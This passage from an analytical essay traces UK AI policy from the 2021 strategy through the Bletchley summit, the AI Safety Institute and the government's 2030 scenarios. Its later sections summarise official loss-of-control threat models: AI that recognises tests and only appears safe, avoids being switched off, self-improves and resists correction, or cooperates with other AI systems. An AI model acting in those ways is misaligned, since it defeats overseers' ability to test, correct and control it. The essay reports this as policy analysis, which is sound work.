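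Political turmoil is a much weaker explanation than low priority for the absence of the horizon scanning. The six-month deadline passed in March 2022, when Johnson was still in office and the two ministers who had signed the strategy were still in their jobs. Even under the looser deadline in the first web version, officials had more than nine months before Johnson announced his resignation. The government met other deadlines from the strategy in that period. It published a standard for algorithmic transparency in November 2021 and a roadmap for AI assurance in December, and announced the pilot of the Standards Hub in January 2022. Eleven days after Johnson's announcement, it published both the Action Plan and the regulation paper. Horizon scanning needed no legislation and could have started with a handful of officials.

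## Whether the strategy led to the 2023 foresight work and the AI Safety Summit

The strategy probably did little to bring about the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Ministers did far more about advanced AI in the eight months before the summit than in the eighteen months after the strategy came out. OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 explains that timing much better than two passages written in 2021. The foresight work of 2023 resembles the horizon scanning that the government had promised, but a different body did it, largely to inform the summit. The most likely trace of the strategy is one sentence in the White Paper on regulation.

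### Existential risk in the White Paper

A new ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), had taken over AI policy by the time its White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, appeared on 29 March 2023. Most of it continues the 2022 plan, with five principles instead of six. DSIT thought it "premature" to regulate large language models specifically, although it admitted that they had developed "beyond expectations". It also raised the idea of requiring companies to report any model above a certain size.

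AGI appears in a box about a proposed central team for assessing risk. DSIT wrote that many AI risks do not fall neatly within one regulator's remit and could go unaddressed. The team would therefore also watch for "high impact but low probability" dangers, including "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence". AGI now had a place in regulatory planning, which it had lacked in 2021. The government also now called the risk improbable, without explaining why. In the next paragraph, DSIT wrote that its approach meant "tolerating a certain degree of risk".

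DSIT also listed horizon scanning among the functions that central government would provide, a year after the earlier of the two deadlines for it had passed. It said officials would bring in "frontier researchers" and help the risk team spot new dangers. But the main purpose of the horizon scanning was to keep the regulatory framework up to date and find opportunities for the AI industry. This is closer to the function the government had suggested in July 2022 than to the AI safety function it had promised in 2021.

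In a response published by CSER, one researcher called the sentence on AGI "encouraging" and looked forward to advising the government on the new functions.

### The Taskforce changes its purpose

The White Paper also mentions a Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government had announced earlier that month in an update to its Integrated Review. Foundation models are large AI models, trained on vast amounts of data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The Taskforce received £100 million and adopted the working methods of the group that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. According to Ritchie and colleagues, its stated aims were "sovereign capabilities", meaning AI under Britain's own control, and the broad adoption of "safe and reliable" models. At this stage, the Taskforce's job was mostly to help the country build and use AI, though ministers also talked about making Britain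 a standard bearer for AI safety.

Two open letters then made the dangers of advanced AI front-page news. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's latest model. Stuart Russell, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Ian Hogarth, a British technology entrepreneur, signed it. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had just left Google to speak freely, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

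Those three company heads, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, also met Rishi Sunak in Downing Street in May. They discussed how severe the existential risk was and, according to Ritchie and colleagues, argued that Britain could lead an international summit. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the AI Safety Institute to the same meeting. Sunak recalled being told that AI's abilities were accelerating, and said that "the pace of development was surprising even to them".

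In June, Sunak announced the summit and said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". His government put Hogarth in charge of the Taskforce, moved its focus to safety and later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth had publicly warned against a race to build AGI, so he was a much more natural choice to lead a safety programme than one meant to build national capability.

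### Bletchley Park and the AI Safety Institute

Some Conservatives objected to inviting China to the summit at Bletchley Park, but Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean much less, and a Chinese delegation came. Ritchie and colleagues count 29 signatories to the Bletchley Declaration, including China, the United States and the European Union. The declaration drew attention to risks from frontier AI, particularly in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and called for international cooperation on safety.

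The AI Safety Summit did not bind anyone to a particular rule. Its more practical results were an agreement that governments and developers would work together to test models, an international panel to report regularly on the science, and a plan for further summits.

The government also turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first state body of its kind. Its officials would test advanced models to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden progress. This gave the government a way to follow AI progress more precisely, as it had said in 2021 it would. The institute received £100 million, far more than the United States or the EU gave their equivalents.

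Sunak still did not want to regulate the companies. He said they should not be "marking their own homework", but that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, called him an "inaction man" for warning about threats to national security without imposing binding requirements.

### Five futures for 2030

Before the summit, the government published three papers about the risks of advanced AI. The first, a discussion paper (UK government, 2023), covered misuse, harm to society and loss of control. Its outside reviewers ranged from Yoshua Bengio, who is very worried about advanced AI, to Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of many such worries. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* describes a second paper, on generative AI up to 2025, which drew partly on intelligence assessments. The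 third, the Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), looked furthest ahead. It drew on consultations with more than 50 experts between April and September, and ministers did not adopt it as policy.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how the Government Office for Science, which gives ministers scientific advice, built its scenarios around five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI would become, who would own it and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate. For each uncertainty, officials chose two plausible extremes for 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. They checked each outcome against every other and removed combinations that made no sense. That left 13, from which experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

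*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the Government Office for Science's fuller account of this work, scores each future from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A high access score means that many people can obtain and adapt the most advanced systems.

| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Open-source developers combine AI tools into autonomous agents, and accidents and attacks follow | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
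| AI disrupts the workforce | Companies automate jobs with fairly narrow systems that mostly work as intended, and the public turns against them | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems are in use, and fraud and other misuse overwhelm the authorities | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A company releases a system that it calls AGI, and nobody can test it for every use | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
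| AI disappoints | Progress slows, businesses struggle to use AI, and investors look elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

None of these futures is mostly pleasant. Officials assumed no new government intervention, so that departments could test how a proposed policy would work in each future. They did not say which was most likely.

The "knife edge" scenario is the closest to the concern raised in the 2021 strategy, yet it scores 4 out of 5 for safety. In it, the company has developed safety measures alongside its technology, and the system has passed the agreed checks. But its testers cannot tell whether it behaves well or only appears to because it recognises a test. Some researchers fear that it could improve its own code and set off the uncontrolled development of a superintelligence. A government that relied on developers to follow good practice would still have a serious problem.

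The scenarios have weaknesses that their authors acknowledged. They had worked quickly to be ready for the summit, so they may have missed some evidence and points of view. The experts voted for variety, which is useful for testing policies but does not make the five chosen scenarios more probable than the eight combinations they rejected.

### AGI and loss of control

The strategy had not defined AGI, but the Government Office for Science defined it as the ability of machines to match or exceed human performance "across most cognitive tasks". The experts it consulted disagreed widely about when this might happen, with estimates that ranged from 2025 to 2070 and included never. Several people at leading AI companies thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years. The office warned that many of those who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in saying so, while independent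 experts generally could not inspect the models.

It then argued that "a focus on the concept of AGI may not be productive". A model that was much better than people at some dangerous tasks and worse at others could do great damage, even though most people would not call it AGI. Officials would therefore learn more by watching for models that can, for example, act without supervision, avoid being switched off, cooperate with other AI systems, recognise a test or improve themselves. These abilities are a better guide for monitoring than the strategy's vague "more general AI", although the office admitted that there was no agreed way to measure them yet.

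On extinction, the office was cautious. It found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future systems that were misaligned or badly controlled, and noted that many experts thought such a threat very unlikely. A model would first have to gain some control over something like weapons or financial systems. It would then have to use that control while defeating people's attempts to stop it. The office described three ways this might come about:

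- a self-improving system pursues its goal in a way that harms people, and avoids correction
- one company's model comes to control many important systems, which then fail in unexpected ways
- people hand over so much to AI that they can no longer manage without it, even when it goes wrong.

Only the first of these depends on a non-aligned system of the kind the government named in 2021. In the third, people could lose control even if no machine tried to take it.

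### How close this came to the 2021 promise

The office's report is the nearest thing to the "medium- and long-term" horizon scanning in the strategy. It looked several years ahead at AI safety, with contributions from officials across Whitehall, including the Ministry of Defence and GCHQ. It also covered AGI much more fully than the government had in 2021.

But horizon scanning is meant to be continuous, and this was a single project with a deadline. The Office for AI did not run it. The project also covered only the seven years to 2030, while the surveys it cited put the date for a 50% chance of human-level AI between 2040 and 2068.

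The foresight work later became more regular, and by 2026 the government had something close to what it had promised in 2021 to deliver within months. In June 2026, the Government Office for Science published an updated set of scenarios with DSIT and the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). The Office said departments across government had used the earlier set. The new set includes "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task and misaligned systems pose severe risks. It also came with a less guarded conclusion, that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms" if governments did not intervene.

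### The case for continuity

Official concern about the most extreme risks of AI predates ChatGPT. The government wrote about non-aligned AGI in 2021, the Ministry of Defence about existential risks from AI in 2022, and DSIT about existential risks from AGI in March 2023, two months before Sunak met the company heads. Someone in government kept raising the subject.

Even so, the White Paper's sentence may not have come from the strategy. Its phrase about "low probability" dangers echoes the 2021 Integrated Review, so the sentence could equally have come from national security planning. In the White Paper, DSIT cited the National AI Strategy for the aim of regulating AI effectively while supporting innovation, and credited the AI Council with advising on the strategy, but did not connect either to AGI. The Government Office for Science did not mention the strategy in the body of its October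 report.

The people involved overlap more than the texts do. The office thanked, among others, Tom Rodden, who had been chief scientific adviser at DCMS and presented slides on the strategy, and Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield of CSER. Hassabis, who had contributed to the AI Council's Roadmap and endorsed the strategy, also advised on the foresight report. Markus Anderljung, who had helped with *Future Proof*, was the lead author of a 2023 paper on regulating "frontier AI", a term that became common around that time.

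This is good evidence that a fairly small community advised the government throughout. It is weaker evidence that the strategy mattered, because the government would have consulted most of these people anyway. For example, any prime minister worried about AI in 2023 would have wanted to talk to the head of Google DeepMind.

### The case for a fresh start

The strategy does not seem to have led to the work of 2023. None of that work started before ChatGPT's release, and the Taskforce began as a way to build and spread AI. It turned to safety only after the open letters and the Downing Street meeting.

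A June 2023 report on AI also suggests that few people remembered the AGI passages. Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, wrote it for the Tony Blair Institute. *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) said that the government's most recent AI strategy made "little to no mention" of AGI, large language models or similar issues. This was harsh, since the strategy had two passages on AGI. But the passages can't have been well known in Westminster if two well-connected politicians and their researchers could dismiss them so easily.

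Blair and Hague also called the government's foresight on AI "mostly ad hoc". They wanted the Office for AI to have a dedicated team that would plan for different futures with every department. The government had promised something close to this in 2021, but Blair and Hague evidently did not think anyone was doing it.

But their report can't have started the foresight work, because the Government Office for Science had begun its research in April, before the report, Sunak's meeting and the announcement of the summit. The office's fuller scenarios report opens with the release of ChatGPT and similar tools, which is the most plausible trigger. The White Paper's promise of horizon scanning a few weeks earlier may also have contributed. The summit then gave the project a deadline and a much larger audience.

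ChatGPT alone does not explain why Britain called the first safety summit and opened the first safety institute, since every government saw it. The EU added rules for general-purpose models to a law it was already writing, and the United States ordered companies to report on their most powerful models. Britain differed in having Google DeepMind in London, a prime minister with close ties to Silicon Valley, and researchers who had been lobbying on extreme risks for years. The strategy may have helped by making those researchers' concerns respectable in Whitehall. But they had concerns, contacts and institutes before it was published, and the summit could plausibly have happened without it.

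In February 2024, the UK government credited 2023 reports by DSIT and the Government Office for Science with laying the groundwork for that agreement.

### Whether the stance lasted

Labour won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but had not introduced them a year later. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 was mainly about growth. In the foreword, Kyle, by then Technology Secretary, mentioned safety as an area where Britain had already led. The following month the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, although Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

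In 2021 the government said that it took the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence seriously, but ministers later became careful about saying what they believed. In the January 2026 debate recorded in the House of Lords' *Superintelligent AI*, the minister said the institute's findings would inform existing regulators. A peer replied by quoting the head of MI5 on autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". In March, Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, said that possible loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts".

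Andy Burnham, the current Prime Minister, was much blunter on 30 November 2026 in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and said that "humans must always retain control". He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027, and he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

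The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, had briefed Burnham on the risks in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute told him that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems.
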